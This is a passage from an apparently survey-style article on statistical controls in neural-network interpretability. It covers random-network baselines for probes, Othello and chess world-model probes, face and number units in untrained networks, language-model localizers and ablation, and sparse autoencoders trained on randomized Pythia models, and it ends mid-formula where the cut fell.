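Critics also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real language is less rigid than the control task, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the ideal solution to the task is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, because the same kind of linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on the control task, depending on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description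 Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes takes many bits to describe, so this measure penalizes it without a separate control task.

Control labels can also rule out shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to predict which ones would let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control,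 with average AUROC gains of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

The three probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 null networks each and the p-value formula from the previous section.

In the sentiment experiment, no layer of BERT was distinguishable from the reinitialized copies, but the test may have missed a moderate advantage. Each probe had 768 inputs and, with tenfold cross-validation, only 900 training sentences, which makes its accuracy noisy. The researchers also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which favours properties that can be identified from individual words. The upward trend in the later layers suggests that a larger test might find a difference.

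The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard set of annotated news text, and kept a separate activation vector for each token. Only BERT's middle layers beat the null. Accuracy also peaked there, as in earlier work. The effects looked large compared with always guessing the most common tag, but they were substantially smaller compared with the reinitialized networks.

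In the geography experiment, the null networks had Pythia-160m's trained embeddings but randomized later layers. Ridge regression on the embeddings alone scored roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. The trained model scored slightly above the null networks in its early layers and about 25 standard deviations above them in its last layers. This gap is large partly because random networks with the same embeddings have very similar scores, so it doesn't imply a large gain in R².

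### From "encoded" to "computed by training"

One could reply that information in the embeddings is still information in the network. If a probe can read a word's part of speech from BERT's first layer, then that layer encodes part of speech, whether or not a random layer would too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, so it focuses on the trained model's gain over the null.

The reply is correct, but it makes "encoded" a very weak claim. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) repeats the point from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that no layer can carry more information about a label than the input does. The input to a language model identifies every word, and so do the activations of most random networks. Layers differ mainly in how easily a simple probe can read the information. Comparing a probe with null networks therefore replaces the claim "this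 layer encodes part of speech" with "training made part of speech easier to read from this layer".

The weaker claim may be enough for someone who only wants a working detector. A probe that reliably flags a certain kind of text does that job even if a probe on a random network would too, although in that case a simple text classifier might do it with less computation. To say that a model has learned a concept, a researcher needs the stronger claim and should also say where the learning happened. In the geography experiment, much of it happened in the embeddings, which the null networks kept.

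### Board games

The controls are most informative when a linear probe can't read the answer from the input tokens. The state of an Othello board is a good example. Each move flips lines of the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour depends on the moves made since a player placed it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. After the model was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) did the same for chess, using 16 million human games, and also trained a probe to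 classify White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as below 1,550 or above 2,050.

| What the probe reads | Trained network (%) | Randomized network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares, linear probe | 79.6 | 73.3 |
| Othello squares, probe with a hidden layer | 98.3 | 74.6 |
| Chess squares, linear probe | 99.6 | 74.7 |
| Chess player's skill, linear probe | 90.5 | 69.3 |

The figures are for the best layer of each network, and the chess results come from the larger of Karvonen's two models. Always answering "empty" would be right for about 53% of Othello squares. Probes on the random network do much better because the list of moves reveals which squares are occupied, and random layers preserve some of that information. A linear probe is only 6.3 points more accurate on the trained network than on the random one.

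The probe with a hidden layer gives much stronger evidence. Such a probe can compute more of the answer itself, so its 98.3% accuracy would be hard to interpret without the random network for comparison. But the extra capacity raised accuracy on the random network by only 1.3 points, leaving a gap of nearly 24 points that must come from training. Li and colleagues describe a single randomized network, which cannot give a p-value below 1/2, but accuracy would have to vary enormously across random initializations to close a gap of this size.

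Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* why the linear probe had done so badly. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. To get the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no linear probe can do, for the same reason it can't combine "not" with "good" and "bad" in the first section's example. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

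Their own randomized baseline is a less useful comparison than Li and colleagues' figures. It scored between 34% and 37%, while always answering "empty" would score about 53%. A properly trained probe can match that score by ignoring the activations, so something else must have gone wrong with this baseline.

Karvonen's skill probe shows how the choice of task can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one. The probe first predicted players' exact ratings, with an average error of 150 points on the trained network and 215 on a random one. Most of the players had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a poor probe's predictions were usually close. The difference was clearer when the probe classified players as weak or strong instead. Oddly, skill probes on random networks improved in the deeper layers, which Karvonen did not explain.

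Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided trained probes because they can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a linear map could align the models' activations closely. But models that receive the same moves might resemble each other for that reason alone, so alignment scores need a random-network baseline as much as probes do.

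### Baselines that leave out the network

An untrained network doesn't show how far a simple method could get with the same input. Garg calls the score of such a method the floor, and measures a probe's result by

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best score the full input allows. For Othello, the floor came from a program that knew who had placed each disc and when, but never flipped any. For claims about language models, it came from classifiers that saw only fragments of spelling or wording.

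| Property | Floor | Probe on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Location of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
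| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The comparison in the first row changes the interpretation of a board-game result. Li and colleagues' linear probe beat the random network by a few points, so training had made a difference. But a similar probe in Garg's analysis did worse than a method that ignores flipping, so the linear probe's result is not evidence that the network tracks the board. The version of the probe that uses "mine" and "theirs" easily beats that method.

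The language-model results are mixed. The truth probe, trained on statements such as "sixty is larger than fifty", still worked on translations between Spanish and English, where wording alone was no help. The user-attribute probes barely beat a text classifier. Garg points out that the conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the result can't show whether the model represents its users. A better text classifier could also raise the baselines and make some of the successes look smaller.

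Spelling is a crude baseline for geography because place names also carry associations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word vectors as a null model that keeps these associations but removes all processing of context. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The averaged vectors for the words in each place name explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with about 88% for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, explained 79%, as much as Pythia-2.8B but clearly less than Llama-2.

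Barenholtz also found that knowing only each place's country, and always guessing that country's average location, would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came mostly from getting the country right. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23, although both correlations were below 0.1 for the word vectors. When the probes' training data left out a whole continent, every representation gave worse predictions of that continent's coordinates than a constant guess. Llama-2 has learned a great deal about where places are, but a probe that fails on an unseen continent is weak evidence for a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation, deriving map-like arrangements of places from regularities in word co-occurrence.

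The same vectors did well on tests of claims about inner states. They separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for 25 language models. They also picked the correct emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of short stories written under instructions not to name it. Some researchers now run such baselines routinely. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about who wrote a text, includes four: character patterns, word patterns, surface statistics such as sentence length, and the model's own input embeddings.

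### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe can beat every baseline and still decode information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose a network copies two inputs into two units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs h₁. A probe can decode x₂ perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ never changes the output. Comparing the probe with random networks can't reveal this, because the comparison doesn't involve the output. Researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

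The networks in the board-game studies evidently use the information that the probes read, since editing it in the activations changed the moves they predicted. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations to change the apparent owner of a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Karvonen erased a piece from the chess model's activations while leaving the written game unchanged. The share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%.

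Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves late in a game from an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This suggests that Othello-GPT also has shortcuts for finding legal moves without the full board. Editing its board representation still changed its late-game moves as expected, so the shortcuts had not replaced that representation.

A model may still make illegal moves even when a probe can decode the board from its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-playing language models against opponents that chose moves to provoke illegal replies. In ordinary test games, even the models trained on small datasets made legal moves at least about 95% of the time. But for most models, at least one of these opponents forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

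## Specialized units: faces, numbers, language and theory of mind

A probe can use every activation in a layer, so its success does not show that any single unit is specialized. Researchers who report face units or number units test each unit separately, mostly with methods that neuroscientists developed for neurons and voxels. Untrained networks contain many units that pass the usual tests. Researchers disagree about how strict the tests should be and whether the units that pass affect the network's behavior.

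### Contrast, test and threshold

To look for face units, a researcher shows the network pictures of faces and of other things, and records every unit's activation for every picture. The researcher then chooses a contrast (such as faces against each other category in turn), a statistical test and a threshold. With n pictures in each of two categories, a common choice is the two-sample t-statistic,

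t = (mean response to faces − mean response to the other category) / (s√(2/n)),

where s is the standard deviation of the responses within a category. Dividing the difference by s alone gives the effect size d, so t = d√(n/2).

Under this formula, t grows with the number of pictures even if the unit's behavior stays the same. Suppose a unit's average response to faces is 0.4 standard deviations above its response to chairs. With 20 pictures per category, t is about 1.3; with 200 it is 4.0, and with 613 it is 7.0. Two studies that use different numbers of pictures can therefore disagree about whether a network has face units, even if they agree about how every unit behaves.

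Researchers can also choose units by adapting the localizer, a short experiment that brain researchers run to find a functional region in each person. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle describe the standard localizer for language in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). People read sentences and lists of non-words, and the researchers pick out the regions that respond more to the sentences. To apply this to a language model, a researcher feeds it the same two kinds of text, ranks all units by how much their activations differ, and keeps the top 1%. Unlike a threshold on t, a percentage cutoff always selects some units, even in a random network or a trained network with no specialized units.

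### Face units in networks that have never seen a face

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for face units in 100 untrained versions of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, each with randomly drawn weights. To select units, they used 200 greyscale images from each of six categories (faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit in the last convolutional layer as a face unit if it responded more strongly to faces than to every non-face category (p < 0.001 for each comparison, with no correction for the number of units).

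On average, 250 of the layer's 43,264 units passed, with a standard deviation of 63 across networks. The share rose from less than 0.01% in the first layer to 0.58% in the last. The face units responded much less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so they were not simply reacting to isolated parts such as an eye. They also responded more to faces than to non-face pictures when tested on four sets of faces not used to select them, one of which was computer-generated.

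Such units could also be used to detect faces. The researchers trained a classifier to separate faces from other objects and tested it on pictures they had not used to select the units or train the classifier. With 465 face units as input, it did about as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer.

These units do not depend on newly initialized weights. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, had already reported face units in a weight-shuffled AlexNet. They also tested weights drawn at random from the trained network's distribution, and the number of face units fell abruptly when they reduced the spread of the weights to 52% of the original. But in the 2021 study, the number hardly changed between 5% and 200% of the standard initialization spread. The two studies used different reference weights and different pictures,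 and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### How many units should pass by chance

Because the 43,264 tests are uncorrected, some units may pass by chance. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to faces and hands. The probability that it tests as responding more strongly to faces than to hands at p < 0.001 is 0.0005. It must also respond more strongly to faces than to the other categories, so its probability of passing the whole test is at most 0.0005. Even if every unit in the layer responded to some other category as strongly as to faces, no more than about 22 (43,264 × 0.0005) should pass on average.

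That limit is generous, because a unit that responded equally to everything would have to beat at least four categories at once by luck. For normally distributed responses, the probability is about 0.00000085, which gives an expected 0.04 units in the whole layer. Correlations between units don't change either average, but they make the count vary more from one network to the next. The units here are far from independent, because the layer consists of 256 filters, each applied at 169 positions.

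Baek and colleagues found more than ten times as many face-selective units as the generous limit on false positives, so multiple testing alone cannot explain their result. Double dipping, the brain-imaging error of selecting and testing units on the same data, cannot explain it either, because the preference reappeared with new faces. Their untrained networks do contain units that respond more to these faces than to these hands, horns, flowers and chairs.

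The selectivity depends on the pictures as much as on the network. A random unit computes an arbitrary mixture of local patterns. If all the pictures in a category look alike, the unit responds similarly to all of them, which makes s small and t large. Some units will happen to respond more strongly to that category than to the others. Baek and colleagues repeated the search with 1,000 categories of photographs and found selective units for 39 of them. Categories whose pictures formed tighter clusters in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). In one group of units they analysed, more preferred horns, another of the original categories, than faces (772 versus 465).

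Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had fewer face units than untrained networks, even when the researchers added a face category to the training data. Adding that category raised the average selectivity of the remaining face units. A researcher who counted face units by this criterion and used the untrained network as a null would conclude that training had not produced them.

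### A stricter criterion

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, came to the opposite conclusion, that training is essential for category selectivity. They tested 35 trained image models and 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random seeds each). A face unit had to respond more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, characters and scrambled images, with t above 7 in every comparison. They then checked the selected units on a separate set of pictures. All the trained models passed, but none of the untrained networks met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes.

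| | Baek and colleagues | Dipani and Ratan Murty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 100 AlexNets | 20, from four architectures |
| Pictures per category | 200 | 288 (144 scrambled) |
| Threshold in each comparison | p < 0.001, or t of about 3.3 | t > 7 |
| Smallest effect size d that passes | About 0.33 | About 0.58 |
| Faces compared with | Hands, horns, flowers, chairs, scrambled faces | Bodies, scenes, objects, characters, scrambled images |
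| New pictures | Four sets of faces; all categories for the classifier | Faces, bodies, scenes and objects from another source |

The later study's threshold requires an effect less than twice as large as the first study's, although its p-value is far smaller. A t of 7 corresponds to a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹², some hundred million times smaller than 0.001, but the later study used more pictures, which lowers the effect size needed to reach a given t. A Bonferroni correction in the first study would have required a t of about 4.9, or an effect size of 0.49. The later criterion is therefore stricter than multiple testing requires, and it excludes units whose preference is real but modest.

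Most of the conflict disappears once the two criteria are stated as effect sizes. Modest preferences for faces arise without training, whereas strong ones seem to need it. The claim about strong preferences is less certain because the later study's wording is ambiguous. Its results section reports that no untrained network met the criterion "across faces, bodies, and scenes", while its methods section states only that several of them had no units above the threshold. An untrained network with a few strong face units and no scene units would fit both descriptions. Since the earlier study was mostly about faces, a separate count for faces would be more informative.

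The two studies' results on separate pictures are harder to reconcile. When Dipani and Ratan Murty lowered the threshold to t > 3, they did find selective units in untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently carry over to the separate pictures, as they had for Baek and colleagues. The lower threshold admits units with an effect size of only 0.25, which are more likely to have been selected because of noise. Dipani and Ratan Murty's separate pictures also included new bodies, scenes and objects, whereas all four of Baek and colleagues' additional sets consisted of faces. A unit that prefers faces to chairs can keep that preference when shown new faces but lose it when shown a new kind of object.

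A direct test would be to run the same search on trained and untrained networks and compare their highest t-statistics, as in the maximum-statistic method. With five untrained copies of an architecture, the lowest possible p-value for a single trained network is 1/6. But if a trained network of each of the four architectures outscored all five of its untrained copies, the combined probability under the null would be (1/6)⁴, or 1/1,296. Twenty untrained networks are therefore enough to show convincingly that training strengthens selectivity, provided the researcher compares the strength of selectivity rather than checking which networks pass a threshold.

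Even a trained unit that passes this test may not be a face detector in any broad sense. Dipani and Ratan Murty ran a second standard localizer, which used frames from colour videos, on the same trained models and obtained very different sets of units, so the label "face unit" depends partly on the pictures used. They also compared the units' average responses to 515 natural photographs with responses in the human brain's face area. The brain responses were almost identical from person to person, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.98, but the best model's correlation with people was 0.32 lower. For example, responses to human and animal faces differed more in the model units than in the brain area.

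### Units that prefer a number

In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognize objects had developed units tuned to the number of dots in a picture. A unit tuned to six, for example, responded most to six dots and less to numbers further from six. They tested each unit with a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effect of the number of dots from the effect of the style of picture. The pictures came in three styles, designed so that a response to dot size, total area or density would not be mistaken for a response to number. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01), while style and the interaction between style and number did not.

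By this criterion, null networks have about as many number units as trained ones, or more.

| Numbers shown | Network | Share of number units |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Trained on objects | 9.6% |
| 1–30 | Same architecture, untrained | 12.8% |
| 1–30 | AlexNet, weight-shuffled | 9.58% |
| 0–4 | Trained on objects | 10.47% |
| 0–4 | Same architecture, untrained | 16.91% |

The first row is the 2019 result, and the second is from Zhang and Wu (2020), *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. The weight-shuffled figure is from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. It is close to the 9.6% in the first row partly by coincidence, since the networks have different architectures. The last two rows are from Nasr and Nieder (2021), *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*. They averaged the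 untrained figure over 100 random initializations.

Jang and colleagues proposed a simple explanation for how random weights could produce number tuning. The responses of many units in earlier layers steadily rise or fall as the number of dots grows. Suppose that for one to five dots, a rising unit gives 0, 4, 6, 7, 7 and a falling unit gives 8, 7, 6, 3, 0. A later unit that adds them gets 8, 11, 12, 10, 7, so it appears tuned to three. If it gives the falling unit three times the weight, the sums are 24, 25, 24, 16, 7, and its preferred number is two. In the shuffled network, units tuned to small numbers received strong input from falling units, as this account predicts.

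Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units reported in 2019 were a statistical error caused by too small a sample. The original study had tested 37,632 units with 336 pictures, seven for each combination of number and style. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of number units in the object-trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share also fell steeply in the untrained network.

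The decline from 9.6% to zero is probably due to the second half of the criterion, which requires style to have no significant effect. More pictures make slight effects easier to detect, so units that are even a little sensitive to style drop out. A small sample does not fully explain the decline. If the units responded to neither number nor style, about 1% would pass by chance regardless of how many pictures or units were tested, which is far below 9.6% but above zero. The larger sample therefore shows that no unit in the object-trained network responded to number alone, but not that the units ignored number.

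Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots in a picture. In this network, 68.4% of the units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 pictures per combination. The strict criterion therefore separates this network, which has learned about number, from networks that have not. However, its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot size varied 50% more than in training, although accuracy remained high for up to four dots.

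Using their original criterion, Nasr and Nieder found that number units differed in quality between trained and untrained networks. About a third of the number units in the untrained network preferred zero, compared with a fifth in the trained one, and the untrained units' preferences clustered towards the two ends of the range. A unit whose response only rises or only falls has its peak at one end, so these may be simple units of the kind that Jang and colleagues described in earlier layers. The average responses of the untrained units were also about eight times more variable. The share of number units is therefore a poor statistic for comparing trained networks with null networks, because it is higher in the null networks. The sharpness or consistency of tuning would be a better one, as long as the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

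### Localizers in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They compared activations on sentences with activations on lists of non-words and selected the units whose activations differed most. According to Hanna and colleagues, these units predicted human brain data better than random units did, and setting them to zero harmed the models' performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the models contain a language network like the one in the human brain. They also reported preliminary results for mathematical reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

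In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up those preliminary results in 16 models, five of which also accept images. Their theory-of-mind localizer contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. In a typical false-belief story, Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them, and the question is where Ana will look. In the photograph version, a camera takes a picture of the drawer before the keys move, and the question is where the keys are in the picture. Both stories require tracking an outdated record, but only the false-belief story involves a mind. The mathematics localizer contrasted hard sums with easy ones.

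For each model, they set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy on three theory of mind tests or three mathematics tests. They did the same with two control sets of equal size, one of the least active units and one chosen at random. They repeated the random choice 15 times per model.

Removing the selected units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than removing the control units on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than removing either the selected or the random ones. The localizers also failed a test of specificity, because removing the units chosen by the mathematics localizer lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing those chosen by the theory-of-mind localizer.

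Low statistical power could account for some of this, since most tests used only 11 models and the two tests with images used five. The theory-of-mind questions also offer only two answers, so accuracy has little room to fall below 50%. But while low power could hide a difference in the expected direction, it would not produce differences in the opposite direction. The results for the least active units and the mathematics localizer both count against the idea that these localizers find what they are named after.

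Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli may explain the failure, since the sums involved only addition and subtraction. The small number of stories is also a problem. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, sampling noise would give about 1,300 units a t-statistic above 2.55. Shuffling the labels of the 20 stories and rerunning the localizer would show how far the real top 1% exceeds the level expected by chance. Both localizers used few stimuli, so their failure doesn't rule out theory-of-mind units that a better localizer would find.

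### What happens when a unit is set to zero

Hanna and colleagues raise a different objection to the language result. They argue that zeroing a unit can damage a model whatever the unit's function, because later layers have learned to work with normal activations, which for many units do not include zero. They also point out that some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Coarsely rounding the activations of these outlier units is enough to ruin a model's performance. If a localizer tends to select outliers, zeroing its units will harm language ability along with everything else, so the damage is not evidence of a language network.

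Two units can both have a standard deviation of 1 while one has an average activation of 0 and the other an average of 20. Setting the first to zero moves it about one standard deviation on a typical input, to its average. Setting the second to zero moves it 20 standard deviations, to a value that the later layers have never received. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would remove the same information about the input as setting it to zero, without the large shift. Hanna and colleagues note that averages are less harmful than zeros but can still produce unusual combinations of activations. They prefer to copy in the activation from a different input.

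A localizer's chance of selecting outliers depends on how it ranks units. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 makes the raw difference between sentences and non-words 20 times larger, so ranking by raw differences strongly favours outliers. The t-statistic stays the same, because the standard deviation also becomes 20 times larger. Ranking by t-statistic would therefore select an outlier only if it responded to the contrast at least as consistently as other units. This makes the objection weaker for localizers that use t-statistics, but it still applies because a single selected outlier could cause much of the damage.

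A random control set does not resolve this objection. If outliers are rare, most random sets contain few of them, so a set that includes the most important outliers will look special. Researchers would need to match the random units to the selected ones in average activation size and show that the damage is selective, for example that it harms language more than arithmetic. Outliers might also explain the puzzling result for the least active units in the mathematics test. If "least active" meant the most negative activations rather than those nearest zero, that control set could have contained outliers too.

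### Choosing units by their effect

A study of grammar had a much clearer result than the theory-of-mind localizers. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for units in Llama-3-8B that help it produce nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word had a predictable part of speech. Ablating the selected units changed the part of speech of the model's next word far more often than ablating randomly chosen units of the same kind.

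The method of selection explains much of the contrast with the localizers. A localizer picks units by how they respond to the input, and then the ablation tests whether they affect the output. Saki Norouzi and colleagues picked units by their estimated effect on the output from the start:

1. For each sentence, they used integrated gradients, the method from the saliency-map test, to estimate how much each unit in the feed-forward layers contributed to the predicted word. They kept the top 5% in each layer.
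2. For each part of speech, they kept the 100 units per layer that appeared most often among the top contributors.
3. They used a chi-squared test to discard units that appeared about equally often for all parts of speech, relative to how common each one was.

Ablating units with large estimated effects should change the output more than ablating random units, most of which contribute little to any given word. The comparison shows that the estimates were good, but it does not test the third step, which determines whether the units are specialized for grammar. Units that passed the first two steps but failed the third would be a more demanding control, because they are influential without favouring any part of speech. A researcher could also ablate only the verb units and check whether performance drops more on verbs than on nouns.

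The third step is also a fairly weak filter. Testing up to 400 units in each of 32 layers means up to 12,800 tests, so a threshold of p < 0.05 could let through about 640 units by chance. The chi-squared test is also circular, because it reuses the counts from the second step, which had already favoured units that appeared often with one part of speech.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues used new sentences to train and test a classifier that predicts the part of speech from which of the selected units are among the top contributors. However, the contribution scores measure influence on the word the model is about to produce, so they already depend on the answer the classifier has to predict. An untrained network could be a useful null. If a classifier could also predict the part of speech from an untrained network's contribution scores, the original classifier's success would be partly due to how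 the scores are defined.

### Whether selective units matter to the network

Causal tests in image networks suggest that a unit's selectivity is an unreliable guide to its importance. The most favourable evidence for selectivity comes from Nasr and Nieder, who trained a classifier to tell how many dots a picture contained from the activations of the number units. When they silenced the units tuned to zero, the classifier became much worse at recognizing empty pictures. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units tuned to other numbers left this ability intact. This is a strong control because both sets consist of number units, and the damage was specific to one number.

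However, the researchers added the classifier to the network, and it learned to use the number units because they were its only input. The experiment therefore shows that the zero units carry information that the others lack, which is closer to a probing result than to evidence about the network's own behaviour. The corresponding test of that behaviour would be to silence number units while the network does its own task, recognizing objects.

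Dipani and Ratan Murty used lesions to test whether selective units explain how well image networks predict brain activity. They fitted a regression from all the units in a layer to each voxel in the brain's face, body and scene areas, then fitted it again without the selective units. The predictions were almost as good, while regressions that used only the selective units did substantially worse. Because the researchers refitted the regression after each lesion, other units could compensate for the missing ones. The result shows that the relevant information was available elsewhere in the layer, but not what the intact network would have used.

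In a third experiment, reported in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) took a network that could already recognize objects and trained it to identify the number of dots, from one to nine. Before this training, the network was right 13.1% of the time, little better than the 11% expected from guessing, yet it already contained number units. If those units were the basis for learning about number, training should have preserved and used them.

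In the last layer before the output, only 2.9% of the original number units kept their preferred number after training, while 80% stopped being selective for number and 17% switched to another number. The trained network was 99.6% accurate. Removing the units that had kept their preference made no noticeable difference to accuracy, while removing everything else in the layer reduced it to 25%.

The first ablation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the surviving units made up only about 0.2% of the layer by the strict definition of a number unit, and a network might lose almost any 0.2% of a layer without harm. The second ablation suggests that the surviving units carried some information, since 25% is more than twice chance level. Comparing them with random sets of the same size would show whether they contribute more or less than other units.

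The reorganization is stronger evidence. The network had number units before it could do the task, and few of them remained once it could. After training, 86% of the units in the last layer responded both to number and to other features of the picture, such as dot size, so the strict criterion for a number unit excludes them. Mistry and colleagues found that the distinctions between numbers came mainly from units that had acquired or changed their preference during training, and that units with mixed responses also contributed.

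## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and with random parts

Units that respond to several things at once, like those that tracked both the number of dots and their size, are common in neural networks and hard to describe. According to the superposition hypothesis, they arise because a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap because only a few features are active at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover these directions. They have tested SAEs with two kinds of control, one that randomizes the network and one that randomizes part of the SAE.

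### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a longer list of latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is often 16 to 64 times as long as h, but the function f sets most of the entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus a constant.

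Suppose h has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could write the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second. It could also write it as 5 times the third, which takes only one latent. Training favours the second solution because it rewards sparsity as well as accuracy. The original SAEs use ReLU for f and minimize the average of

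‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations and λ sets how much they cost. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

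Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Four are common:

- Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is the R² of the reconstruction, which equals 1 minus the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the total variance of h.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a short description fits a latent. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate it.
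- Sparse probing measures whether one latent, or a handful, can stand for a concept. The researcher picks the latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on those latents alone.
- Causal editing measures control over the output. In a test called RAVEL, the researcher replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to change the country the model names without changing the language it thinks people speak there. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving other facts alone.

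By this definition, an edit that does nothing gets a causal-editing score of about 0.5, because it fails completely at the first task and succeeds completely at the second.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four versions of each model: the trained network, the untrained network, a re-randomized network, and a re-randomized network that kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a noise control, which kept all the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

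They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, describe them. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Explained variance followed a similar pattern, with the randomized networks generally closer to the trained network than to the noise control.

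The noise control scored near chance even though it had trained weights. The randomized networks had learned little or nothing but scored well, and unlike the noise control, they had a consistent embedding for each token. Their latents could therefore be easy to describe simply because they respond to particular tokens.

To check this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens,

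H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

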